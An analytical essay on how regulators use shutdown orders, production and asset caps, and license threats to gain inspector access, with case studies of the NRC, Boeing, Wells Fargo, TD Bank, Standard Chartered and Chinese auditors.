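*Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (2006), a report critical of the industry's safety, counts 38 American reactors that shut for at least a year in the 27 years after the Three Mile Island accident. The orders described here covered 13 reactors, several of them only briefly, so owners probably began most of the long shutdowns themselves. The NRC could still control the restart. In July 1988 it listed seven closed reactors that needed its authorization to run, only two of which were at Peach Bottom.

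The agency has also reacted more mildly to sleeping workers. In 2007 a guard at Peach Bottom filmed other guards asleep on duty, and a New York television station broadcast the videos. The NRC did not close the plant. Lochbaum, who wrote about both episodes for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that they were alike because managers knew about the sleeping and tolerated it both times. He also says the NRC did not fine the company, but the NRC's enforcement list shows a proposed fine of $65,000 in January 2009. A sleeping guard is less dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator, which may justify some of the difference. Still, managers who compared the two cases could not have been sure the agency would order a shutdown the next time.

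### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor run by FirstEnergy, but did not issue it. Cracks had turned up at another plant in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way around could break off and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to do it at the end of March 2002, when it already planned to stop the reactor for refueling.

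The NRC's staff had strong but indirect evidence against waiting. The owners of the six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had all found cracks and leaks, and three had found the more dangerous cracks that run around the nozzle. FirstEnergy had not looked at 24 of Davis-Besse's 69 nozzles since 1998, and it had never inspected four of those. The staff thought it "highly probable" that the reactor was leaking in violation of its license.

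Travers (2001) sent the commissioners a draft order on November 21 in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. The order would have taken effect immediately and required FirstEnergy to shut down the reactor by December 31, inspect every nozzle and keep the plant cold until the NRC's staff accepted the results. The staff intended to issue it after five working days.

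At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the company replied the next day, offering to shut down the reactor by February 16, lower its temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing," and the agency later learned that the operator would also have his regular duties.

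The reactor ran until February without an accident. In March 2002, during the inspection, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. A December shutdown would have ended the danger seven weeks sooner, but it would not have prevented the corrosion, which had probably taken several years.

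The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, replied on behalf of all the commissioners that this finding was incorrect. He wrote that the August request had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running until February. The inspection found nozzle cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by the hole in the lid, because nobody had known about it.

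Meserve is right that the hole came as a surprise. His claim of unanimity is weaker, because GAO found that some staff were concerned about letting the plant keep running, although none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute his position on money, partly because the agency had not documented the meeting at which it made the decision. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until a year later.

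GAO concluded that the process lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so its staff borrowed guidance for approving license changes and did not always follow it. They multiplied the yearly chance that a nozzle would break (1 in 50) by the chance that the reactor core would then be damaged (about 1 in 370), and got an added risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. The guidance normally ruled out changes that added more than 1 in 100,000. Officials answered that the plant would run for only seven more weeks, but their estimate for that period was also ten times the limit in separate guidance on relaxing safety requirements. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was higher because the calculation ignored corrosion. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance for shutdown decisions.

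Another dispute bears more directly on whether the threat was believable. The official in charge of reactor regulation told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a legal basis for it. Meserve replied that no senior staff member remembered hearing such doubts, and that the agency would have issued the order if the company had not justified a later date. If the Inspector General's account is correct, the order was a bluff that still brought the shutdown forward by six weeks. FirstEnergy could not have known what the official privately intended, but it had learned that the agency would bargain over a deadline set for safety reasons.

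The Inspector General also found that the NRC had come to demand "absolute proof" of danger before closing a plant. GAO later pointed out that only a shutdown could provide that proof. Meserve had told the Inspector General that the staff needed a confirmed leak only if they based the order on a license violation, and that they had planned to base it on a lack of reasonable assurance instead. Stello had relied on the same ground in 1987, though he also had confirmed reports of what the operators were doing. A regulator whose inspectors cannot get into a firm will seldom have such reports. If it insists on proof before it acts, the firm benefits from keeping the inspectors out.

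The NRC was firmer once it knew about the hole. According to a later NRC (2002) letter, the agency wrote to FirstEnergy on March 13, 2002, listing the actions it expected, including getting NRC approval before restarting. Approval took two years and required the company to commission an independent review of the plant's safety culture every year for five years. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* quoted a FirstEnergy spokesman as saying that ten managers and executives had left over the affair. The March letter was less formal than the order the NRC had withheld, but it kept the reactor closed for much longer than the seven weeks in dispute.

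### Confirmatory orders

Many NRC orders let a plant keep running on conditions its owner has accepted. A confirmatory order makes a firm's promises legally binding, usually after the firm and the agency have settled a case in mediation. The NRC typically gives up a fine or a notice of violation in return. Because the firm has agreed to the terms, the agency avoids a long dispute. If the firm later breaks its promises, the breach of the order is itself a ground for revoking the license.

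In November 2020 the NRC issued an order to Arizona Public Service, the operator of the Palo Verde plant. The agency believed the company had changed a storage system for used fuel without the required evaluation and license amendment, and had not properly analyzed what would happen if a storage cask tipped over. The order recorded the commitments the company had made in mediation that September, and the NRC dropped the violations.

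The terms of these orders can be mild. In May 2016 the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan settled a case about a leaking water tank by promising to teach its staff the lessons of the leak, share them with other reactor operators, review its procedures and change its public outreach program. A 2009 order at Peach Bottom, issued after one employee hid an arrest and another gave false personal information, required more training and an article for two professional newsletters about the lessons. Orders like these probably cost a large utility little, but they could still help a regulator get access, because the same kind of agreement could set a date for handing over particular records.

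It is hard to tell whether the NRC became less willing to issue orders in 2025 and 2026. It took about as many serious enforcement actions in 2025 as in 2024, and few of the 2024 actions were orders. Shutdown orders are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence of a change. The cut in routine inspection hours the agency approved in March 2026 may matter more, because it could leave the NRC more dependent on tips like the one that led to the Peach Bottom shutdown.

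## Caps on output and growth

Unlike a shutdown order, a cap stops only a firm's planned growth and lets it keep serving existing customers. Delay hurts the firm, because the regulator can simply refuse until the firm shows that it deserves permission to expand. Uber likewise had to show that it deserved a new license whenever one of its short London licenses ran out.

Since 2018 American regulators have capped the output or growth of three very large firms, Wells Fargo, Boeing and TD Bank, because of bad management and poor quality. None of them had denied inspectors access. The cases are only indirect evidence about access, but they show how much a cap hurts a large firm and how long regulators are willing to keep one in place.

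### Boeing's monthly ceiling

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that model the next day. On January 24 the FAA (2024) let them return to service after inspections, but announced that it would not approve faster production of the MAX or new production lines for it until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. The announcement gave no number, but in practice the ceiling was 38 aircraft a month.

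At the same time, the FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factory at Renton, Washington, and in the Kansas factory of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). A six-week audit found multiple cases in which the two companies had allegedly broken quality-control requirements. The agency gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan to correct them, and senior FAA officials then met with the company weekly to review its performance figures.

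Boeing could not build 38 aircraft a month for most of 2024, so the cap did not limit its output. It delivered 265 of its 737s that year, about 22 a month, and some of those had been in storage. Its managers had slowed the line to fix defects, and a strike closed it in the autumn. Output reached 38 only in the spring of 2025, and in October the FAA allowed 42. If Boeing could have gone straight to 42 that spring, the cap reduced its output by about four aircraft a month for five months, a total of 20 aircraft, or about two weeks' production.

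The FAA's refusal to approve new production lines may have mattered more, because a line takes years to prepare. Boeing had been working since 2023 on a fourth MAX line in Everett, Washington, which it planned to open in the summer of 2026. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company needed that line to reach its highest production rates, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

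The cap also affected airlines. The day after the announcement, Southwest Airlines cut the number of MAX aircraft it expected to receive in 2024 (Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*). Boeing's troubles would have delayed many of those aircraft even without the cap, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction the FAA caused.

### Certificates for individual aircraft

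The FAA also had leverage over Boeing through airworthiness certificates. An airline cannot fly a new aircraft without this certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's own employees used to issue the certificates on the FAA's behalf. The agency took that authority back for the MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and was still issuing the certificate for every new MAX in December 2024. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

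For a regulator that wants access, this hold may be more useful than the cap, because certification gives inspectors a reason to examine each aircraft, while the cap limits how many leave the factory. If Boeing had turned inspectors away in 2024, it could have kept building aircraft but could not have delivered any, and the FAA would not have had to suspend or revoke anything. The public would have gone without new aircraft but kept the ones already flying.

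It is also easier for a regulator to justify taking back authority it has lent to a firm than taking away a license, since the firm never had a right to certify its own products. But the regulator needs enough staff to certify the products itself. Otherwise, it would delay deliveries even when the firm cooperated.

### Did the FAA end the cap or raise it?

In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing to build 47 aircraft a month, but news reports disagree about whether a cap was still in force at the time. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* reported that output was "currently capped at 42". AviationPros reported that the FAA had lifted the cap in October 2025, and Shafaqna's *Boeing's new step to boost production* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story, also reported that the cap was "removed" that month.

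The disagreement is partly about the word "lift," which can mean either to raise or to end. The FAA ended the limit of 38 in October 2025, but Boeing still went through another FAA examination, known as a capstone review, before moving to 47. It is most accurate to say that the FAA raised the ceiling twice and that Boeing needed its approval each time.

Boeing tested its production system at the higher rate before the final review began. FAA inspectors then carried out what the agency called extensive reviews of the production lines. Ortberg plans to raise the rate by five aircraft at a time, with about six months between steps. The FAA's original announcement set no numerical standard and required only that the agency be satisfied. That gives officials room to refuse an increase, but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether Boeing earned one.

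The ceiling of 42 aircraft a month probably limited Boeing. Ortberg said the company had needed little time to settle at that rate after leaving 38, which suggests it had spare capacity (CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* (2026)). The ceiling of 47 probably did not limit Boeing at first, because it could not make wings fast enough and took longer than expected to settle at that rate (Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). The next step is 52, which Boeing now aims to reach in 2027. Stephanie Pope, who runs its commercial aircraft business, told reporters in July 2026 that the company would use its own safety risk assessment to decide when it was ready (Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026)).

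### Wells Fargo's seven years

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Wells Fargo's employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for, and other abuses had come to light. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the company had pursued growth without managing the risks. The company also agreed to replace four directors within the year, and every current director had to sign the order.

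The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo applied to the whole company's assets, averaged over the current quarter and the one before, according to the text reprinted in the blog post *Historic Federal Reserve Restrictions on Wells Fargo* (2018). Wells Fargo could therefore exceed the limit in one quarter if it had been as far under it in the previous one. Any other excess needed written approval from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the agreement of the head of supervision in Washington.

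The Federal Reserve pointed out that Wells Fargo could still accept deposits and make consumer loans under the asset cap. But $10 billion of new deposits adds $10 billion in cash to a bank's assets. Once Wells Fargo reached the cap, it could grow one part of its business only by shrinking another, and a sudden inflow of deposits was a problem because it could push the bank over the cap.

To end the cap, Wells Fargo had to write plans to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, carry them out, and have outside experts acceptable to the San Francisco Reserve Bank review the results. The first review was due by September 30, 2018, according to *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under these terms the cap could have ended within a year, but it lasted seven years and four months.

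In addition to the outside review, the Federal Reserve's San Francisco staff did their own examinations, and the Board in Washington removed the cap on their recommendation (the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent*). The cap ended on May 30, 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2025) announced this four days later. The rest of the 2018 order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve concluded that the repairs to governance and risk management had been effective (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*, 2026).

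### How much did the cap cost Wells Fargo?

Nobody can know how large Wells Fargo would have become without the cap, but the profit it missed can be roughly estimated. If it had grown 4% a year and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, after seven years it would have held about $616 billion more in assets and made about $24 billion more in total profit. With growth of 2% a year, the missed profit is about $11 billion. The company earned $5.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so even the higher figure is only a little more than one year's profit at that rate.

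These figures overstate the loss to shareholders. A bank has to finance part of its assets with shareholders' money, and an extra $616 billion in assets might have required around $55 billion of it. Wells Fargo's shareholders did not have to supply that money and could invest it elsewhere. But the calculation leaves out losses that are harder to count, such as clients who moved to other banks and did not return.

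Investors clearly thought the cap was costly, since Wells Fargo's shares surged when it ended (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025)). The company's growth afterward suggests the same. In late 2025 its lending to large companies was up 14%, and within a year it rose from 14th to eighth place in a ranking of investment banks, according to The Daily Upside's *Freed from Asset Cap, Wells Fargo Ramps up Lending*. Some of its rise in the ranking followed a hiring spree, which the cap had not forbidden.

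The loss also built up slowly, as Schelling advised for such penalties. With 4% growth, the cap would have cost about $0.8 billion in the first year and $6.2 billion in the seventh. If giving access cost $1 billion, as in the earlier example, a firm that expected the regulator to lift the cap after a year would do better to refuse. As with a shutdown, the strength of the threat depends on how long managers expect the regulator to hold out, and the seven-year cap on Wells Fargo probably makes them expect longer.

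The cap hurt some customers. While it was in place, Wells Fargo gave priority to borrowers with higher credit scores, according to The Daily Upside, so people with weaker credit probably found it harder to borrow there. Many of them could go to another bank, though perhaps on worse terms. In April 2020, the Federal Reserve eased the cap in response to the pandemic by no longer counting loans that Wells Fargo made to small businesses under two relief programs. This exception limited the harm to the public while keeping the cap in place. A similar exception would have been much harder to arrange for a bank that had lost its charter.

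### TD Bank and the threat to shrink it

On October 10, 2024, the day TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at their September 30 level, which was $434 billion according to TD Bank Group (2024), the Canadian parent. The cap does not apply to the group's securities business or to anything it owns outside the United States.

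According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), TD agreed to the cap to avoid the cost of proceedings that the Comptroller intended to open against it. The cap is measured as an average over two quarters, similar to the method the Federal Reserve used. It lasts until the bank complies with the whole order and the OCC ends it. A Deputy Comptroller may temporarily suspend the cap because of "unusual circumstances at the Bank", but it is less clear whether that phrase covers an emergency in the wider economy, like the one in 2020.

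Unlike the announced terms for Boeing and Wells Fargo, the order also provides for escalation. If TD misses its compliance deadline, the OCC may make it cut its assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% in each later year of noncompliance. The bank has 30 days after receiving the notice to submit a plan for the cut, and 60 days to carry out the plan once the examiner in charge accepts it.

A 7% cut from $434 billion would be about $30 billion. Five such cuts in a row would leave the bank with about $302 billion, 30% less than when it signed. The OCC measures each cut from the bank's latest quarterly total, not from the original ceiling, so earlier reductions don't count toward the next one. The article on growth does not state whether the bank could later grow back.

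The deadline is in an action plan that TD wrote and the examiner had to accept. Outsiders cannot easily tell when it falls, which makes the threat harder for them to judge. However, the threat only has to be credible to TD, which knows the date.

The threat of a forced cut in assets is fairly credible because the bank can choose what to sell, and selling government bonds to other investors doesn't hurt depositors. TD has already used some of that flexibility. Soon after the order, it planned to sell up to $50 billion of low-yielding securities and reduce its assets by about 10% (*TD US to sell up to $50bn of securities*), which would leave it about $43 billion below the ceiling. A later cut might have to come from loans, which would hurt borrowers more and make officials more reluctant to order it.

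A bank under an asset cap can still increase its profit by replacing assets that earn little with assets that earn more. TD's American profits, for example, were growing rapidly in August 2026, according to *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026), and the bank planned to open 100 new branches in the United States by the end of 2028. The OCC also requires TD to get the examiner's agreement before it opens any branch or enters a new market, and requires its board to certify that the repairs have enough money and staff before the bank pays a dividend.

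The order also required TD to hire an independent consultant, approved by the examiner, to assess its whole anti-money-laundering program. TD must give the consultant all the information requested. The consultant must send the report to the examiner and TD's board at the same time, so that managers cannot soften it first. The OCC can also ask for the consultant's working papers.

TD had not finished the repairs by December 2026. It had spent $561 million on them that fiscal year and expected to spend $350 million to $400 million in the next, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Its chief executive, Raymond Chun, expected to complete the planned actions in 2027, including checks on who the bank's customers are and reviews of old transactions (MarketBeat's *What Toronto Dominion Bank (TD) Said on Its Q4 Earnings Call*). The OCC will then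 have to test whether the changes last, so the cap may continue after TD considers the work done. No forced cut appears to have taken place.

### The three caps compared

| | Boeing | Wells Fargo | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 38 MAX aircraft a month, later 42 and 47 | $1.95 trillion in assets | $434 billion in assets at two US banks |
| Duration | 21 months at 38; later increases still needed approval | 7 years and 4 months | Over 2 years by December 2026, apparently still in force |
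| Loss to the firm | Little in 2024; perhaps 20 aircraft in 2025 | Very roughly $11–24 billion in profit, less after allowing for capital not needed | Unknown; US profits still growing |
| Cost to the public | Later deliveries to airlines, mostly from Boeing's own problems | Less lending to people with weaker credit | Little visible so far |
| Repairs | Enough for the FAA to approve two increases | Governance and risk management, to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction | Most planned actions, but not customer checks or reviews of old transactions |

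These sanctions harmed the public much less than revoking any of the three licenses would have, which helps explain why regulators imposed them. The firms' losses are much less certain, because each estimate depends on a guess about how fast the firm would have grown.

The table also suggests that a cap hurts a firm less when its customers have few other suppliers. Borrowers whom Wells Fargo turned away could use another bank. Airlines that want aircraft the size of the MAX have few alternatives apart from Airbus, and Boeing had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order in April 2026. Many of the sales Boeing could not complete in 2025 were only postponed, while the airlines had to wait. In a market with few suppliers, a cap may therefore hurt the firm less and the public more than the same cap would in banking.

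### Objections to caps

The most obvious objection to caps is that they can take a long time to work, as with the seven years Wells Fargo spent under one while it fixed its management. Officials may also keep a cap longer than necessary, because the public will blame them if they lift it and another scandal follows, but few people will notice the loans that a capped bank did not make. Outsiders cannot tell whether Wells Fargo or the regulator was slower, because the Federal Reserve does not publish its examinations.

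Wells Fargo also continued to get into trouble while the cap was in force. A letter to the Federal Reserve from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists a $385 million settlement over insurance and a $35 million Securities and Exchange Commission fine for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients. These cases weaken any claim that limiting a bank's size quickly changes how its employees behave, but they do not prove that the cap failed, because it was aimed at governance and some of the conduct may have begun before 2018.

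The escalation clause in TD's order seems intended to discourage delay, because a bank that misses its deadline can be made to cut its assets. Its effect is hard to assess until TD reaches that deadline or the OCC uses the clause. Even a 7% cut would come too late for a regulator that wants to see a firm's records this month.

A second complaint is that caps are blunt. An asset ceiling treats a mortgage to a reliable borrower the same as a loan that helps a criminal, and it can push a bank out of safe, low-yielding assets into riskier ones. The limit on Boeing was better targeted because it applied only to the aircraft with the quality problem. Regulators link the misconduct to growth, arguing that both banks expanded faster than their controls. That is a reasonable argument for stopping expansion, but it is not a reason to prefer total assets as the measure. The main advantage of total assets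 is that banks already report them every quarter.

Critics can also object that a cap leaves a dominant firm as dominant as before. Wells Fargo, for example, kept everything it had built during its misconduct. But a cap set in dollars tightens with inflation. American prices rose by nearly 30% during the Wells Fargo cap, so the company's permitted size fell by more than a fifth in real terms while its rivals could grow. Inflation does not tighten a cap on aircraft, and neither kind of cap would much affect a firm that doesn't want to grow.

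Enforcing a cap also requires an accurate count. The FAA could easily check Boeing's output because every finished aircraft needed a certificate. A bank reports its own assets, and the regulator trusts those reports partly because its examiners work on site. If a bank shut the examiners out, the regulator could still impose a cap, but it would have to enforce it with the bank's own figures or with records from outside firms such as auditors and trading partners.

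## Cases in which a threatened license opened the door to inspectors

None of the three firms under a cap had kept inspectors out, but Standard Chartered, a London bank, came closer. In September 2006 New York's bank regulators asked for a year's figures on payments that its New York branch had handled for Iranian clients. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *ORDER PURSUANT TO BANKING LAW § 39* (2012), the bank searched its records for 2005 and 2006, found 2,626 payments worth more than $16 billion, and gave the regulators data covering only four days.

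The regulators did not realize what was missing, and in 2007 they lifted a 2004 agreement requiring the bank to improve its controls against money laundering. A bank executive had warned that the agreement was hurting the bank's "growth ambition" far beyond the United States. The agreement had given the bank an incentive to appear reformed as well as to reform, and a cap can create the same incentives.

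New York threatened the branch's license in 2012, which nobody had done in 2006. Eight days later, the bank agreed to take in inspectors.

### Eight days in August 2012

On August 6, 2012, Benjamin Lawsky, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, accused Standard Chartered of hiding about 60,000 payments for Iranian clients, worth at least $250 billion, by removing the clients' names from the messages sent to its New York branch. He also accused the bank of obstructing examiners. New York had created the department in 2011 by merging its banking and insurance regulators.

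Lawsky ordered the bank to appear on August 15 and show why he should not revoke its license, and why he should not suspend its dollar clearing, the settling of payments made in dollars, until a formal hearing on revocation. The branch cleared about $190 billion a day for clients around the world. He also ordered the bank to immediately admit, and pay for, a monitor chosen by his department.

The possible suspension made the threat urgent because Standard Chartered's branch could have lost its main business before it had a chance to argue to keep its license. Uber, by contrast, later kept its London cars running through two long appeals.

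Investors took the threat to Standard Chartered's license seriously. The bank's shares closed 16.5% lower on August 7, a loss of $9.1 billion, according to the Associated Press (2012), though they recovered a little by the end of the week. Chirantan Barua, an analyst at Sanford Bernstein, estimated that losing the license could cut the bank's earnings by 40% (American Banker's *N.Y. Law Allows for Shutdown of Standard Chartered*).

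The bank was worth about $55 billion before the fall, so if its value dropped by the same 40% as its earnings, L in the earlier model was roughly $22 billion. The bank eventually paid $340 million to settle, or about 1.5% of L. If only a tenth of the fall on August 7 reflected fear that the bank would lose its license, investors put the chance of that at about 4%, well above the 1.5% threshold. The columnist Jonathan Weil, who described the risk of revocation as "however slight" (Weil 2012), may have been right, but the bank would still have had good reason to settle.

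Standard Chartered at first claimed that all but $14 million of the payments had been legal, and it considered suing Lawsky for damaging its reputation, according to American Banker's *StanChart*. It had proposed a fine of $5 million. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, raised the case with the U.S. Treasury Secretary three times in two days.

Federal agencies had not taken as hard a line as Lawsky (The Independent's *Standard Chartered stumps up $340m for Iran links*). They had been investigating since 2010 and hoped to settle by early September. Lawsky told the Treasury about his order only hours before announcing it, according to a profile, *Benjamin Lawsky* (2013). On August 13 federal regulators asked him to drop his case in favor of a joint settlement, and he ignored them, according to the Reuters account in South China Morning Post's *What Benjamin Lawsky's tough stance on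 Standard Chartered over Iran means*. The same account describes intense pressure on the bank's managers from shareholders who wanted a settlement, and bank officials' fear that Lawsky would release more embarrassing documents.

The bank settled on August 14, the day before the hearing. Besides paying the $340 million, it agreed to install a monitor who would report directly to Lawsky's department for at least two years, and to let the department place its own examiners at the bank (New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered* (2012)). It also agreed that the conduct involved at least $250 billion, a figure it had disputed all week.

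The case is weaker evidence about access than it looks. The bank had itself told American agencies in 2010 that it was reviewing its past payments, and Lawsky's staff had already read more than 30,000 pages, including internal emails. According to Reuters, the settlement talks were mostly about the size of the penalty. A monitor may have seemed a small concession next to $340 million, and the bank might have accepted one in a federal settlement without any threat to its license. The threat did make the bank settle much faster, after the federal investigation had gone on for more than two years.

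Bankers also had no record by which to judge Lawsky, because his department was a year old. They could look up how federal agencies had treated other banks, but industry officials called it unheard of for a state regulator to threaten a global bank's license on his own (WFAE's *Settlement Spotlights Upstart N.Y. Regulator* (2012)). Economists who revised Selten's chain-store game found that a little doubt about what kind of opponent one faces can be enough to deter.

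### What the monitor found

In 2013 and 2014 the monitor tested the New York branch's system for detecting suspicious payments. The branch's rulebook did not match most of the tests the system was running, and those tests contained errors, so the system missed a large number of potentially risky payments. Many came from the bank's businesses in Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates.

In August 2014 Standard Chartered agreed to pay another $300 million (New York State Department of Financial Services, *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank To Suspend Dollar Clearing For High-Risk Clients*, 2014). It also stopped clearing dollars for high-risk retail business clients in Hong Kong, and had 90 days to finish dropping many of its smaller business clients in the Emirates or lose dollar clearing for them too. The bank needed the department's approval to open dollar accounts in New York for new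 customers. These limits would last until the monitor was satisfied with the detection system.

The monitor's findings are part of A in the model. They cost Standard Chartered nearly as much as the original settlement, not counting lost business. A bank that had foreseen this in 2012 might have resisted longer, although the combined $640 million was only about 3% of the estimated loss from revocation.

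Standard Chartered kept its license after its second offense, as BNP Paribas did after an $8.9 billion fine for violations over most of a decade (Smith (2014), in *Lawsky puts the shackles on Standard Chartered after repeat offense*). By then other banks had reason to doubt that Lawsky would revoke a large bank's license. But he had shown that he would take away parts of a bank's dollar business, which probably made that smaller threat more believable.

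Access lasted much longer than the original two years. New York extended the monitor's term in 2014 and again in 2016, and the monitor left on December 31, 2018. An independent consultant chosen by the department took over the next day for up to a year (Hamblin 2018, *Monitoring for Standard Chartered ends in New York*), and the department could extend that term by another year.

Even so, inspectors at the New York branch did not see or stop everything. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *CONSENT ORDER UNDER NEW YORK BANKING LAW §§ 39 and 44* (2019), the bank handled more than $600 million in illegal payments for Iranian parties between November 2008 and July 2014. Most passed through New York, several dozen of them as late as 2014. Bank staff discovered in March 2012 that clients were using its online system from Iran, but the bank did not fully block this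 until July 2014. Once the bank decided to block payment instructions faxed from Iran to its Dubai branch, it did so in less than a week. The people who delayed these decisions worked mainly in Dubai and London, while the monitor's job was to examine the New York branch.

The bank paid $180 million over those payments. The department gave substantial weight to its cooperation, which included producing many documents and making staff available for interviews, and to its new managers and stronger controls since about 2014. By then the bank was much more open with its regulator than in 2006, when it supplied four days of data, but fines, new executives and the monitor's long stay may explain the change better than fear of losing its license.

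In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) also issued a cease-and-desist order against the bank and fined it $100 million, a significant part of that sum for giving examiners incomplete answers.

### Auditors who refused and kept their registration

A longer dispute over access concerned the auditors of Chinese companies whose shares trade in the United States. Firms that audit companies listed there must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects them. Registration is therefore a license in the sense used here.

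For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept PCAOB inspectors from fully examining the work of registered firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly by invoking state secrets laws (DLA Piper 2022). The firms stayed registered, but the PCAOB does sometimes revoke registrations. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon 2026) reports that in November 2026 the board announced the largest mass revocation in its history, covering 97 audit firms.

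The clearest case of a failed threat came from the same dispute. In December 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the large accounting networks, which had refused to hand over papers it wanted for fraud investigations. In January 2014 an administrative judge barred four of them from practicing before the SEC for six months, which would have stopped them from auditing American-listed companies. The firms appealed, so the ban did not take effect, and in February 2015 the SEC settled for $500,000 from each. By then the SEC had begun to receive the firms' papers through China's securities regulator, but the PCAOB still could not inspect the firms.

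An auditor that obeyed the Americans risked prosecution in China, and that risk was so great that even a believable threat of a ban might have failed. A ban would also have left many companies looking for a new auditor at short notice, including American companies with large Chinese businesses, and the SEC had to consider those companies' investors.

### The three-year clock

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatens the companies that hire the auditors rather than the auditors themselves. Each year that the PCAOB cannot fully inspect the auditors in a country because of that country's government, the SEC puts the companies that used them on a list. Under the original Act, the SEC had to ban trading in a company's shares after three consecutive years on the list. The first year that counted was 2021, so the earliest bans would have come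 in 2024. The Act put the U.S. stock listings of more than 200 companies based in China at risk (Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022)), including the online retailer Alibaba.

In August 2022, 20 months after the Act became law, Chinese authorities signed an agreement with the PCAOB that let the board choose, without their input, which firms and audits to inspect. Inspections began within weeks. On December 15 the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It withdrew its earlier findings to the contrary, which reset the three-year clock (Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022)).

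The board's chair, Erica Williams, said that only the leverage Congress created had made this possible (PCAOB 2022). The timing supports her claim, although a regulator has some reason to flatter the legislature that gave it new powers. More than ten years of negotiation and one lawsuit had failed, and the Chinese authorities gave way before the first ban could take effect.

The board decides whether access was complete, and a board that did not want to expel 200 companies could have been tempted to call partial access complete. The inspectors' findings are good evidence that it did not. They reviewed eight audits in 2022, four by KPMG's firm in mainland China and four by PwC's in Hong Kong, and the board reported serious deficiencies in seven of them in May 2023. Inspectors who saw only files that officials had tidied up would probably have found fewer problems, although the findings do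 not prove that they saw everything they asked for.

Inspections were still going on in October 2026, almost four years later. Demetrios Logothetis, the board's chairman, spent four days in China, watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The American side insisted it would not lower its standards, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). Officials in Washington were also examining the 2022 agreement more closely, so continued access may depend on politics in both countries.

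The Act also counted only consecutive years, so China could have admitted inspectors one year in every three and never triggered a ban. In late December 2022 Congress cut the period from three years to two. A government could still shut inspectors out every other year, but its companies would remain one refusal away from a ban, which few investors would tolerate.

### Why two of the threats worked

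| | Standard Chartered, 2012 | Chinese auditors, 2012–15 | Chinese listed companies, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Loss of New York license and dollar clearing | Six-month ban on US audit work | Ban on US trading of their shares |
| Who else would have paid | Clients, mostly abroad | Companies that needed an auditor, and their investors | American shareholders |
| Time allowed | 9 days | No fixed deadline | 3 years |
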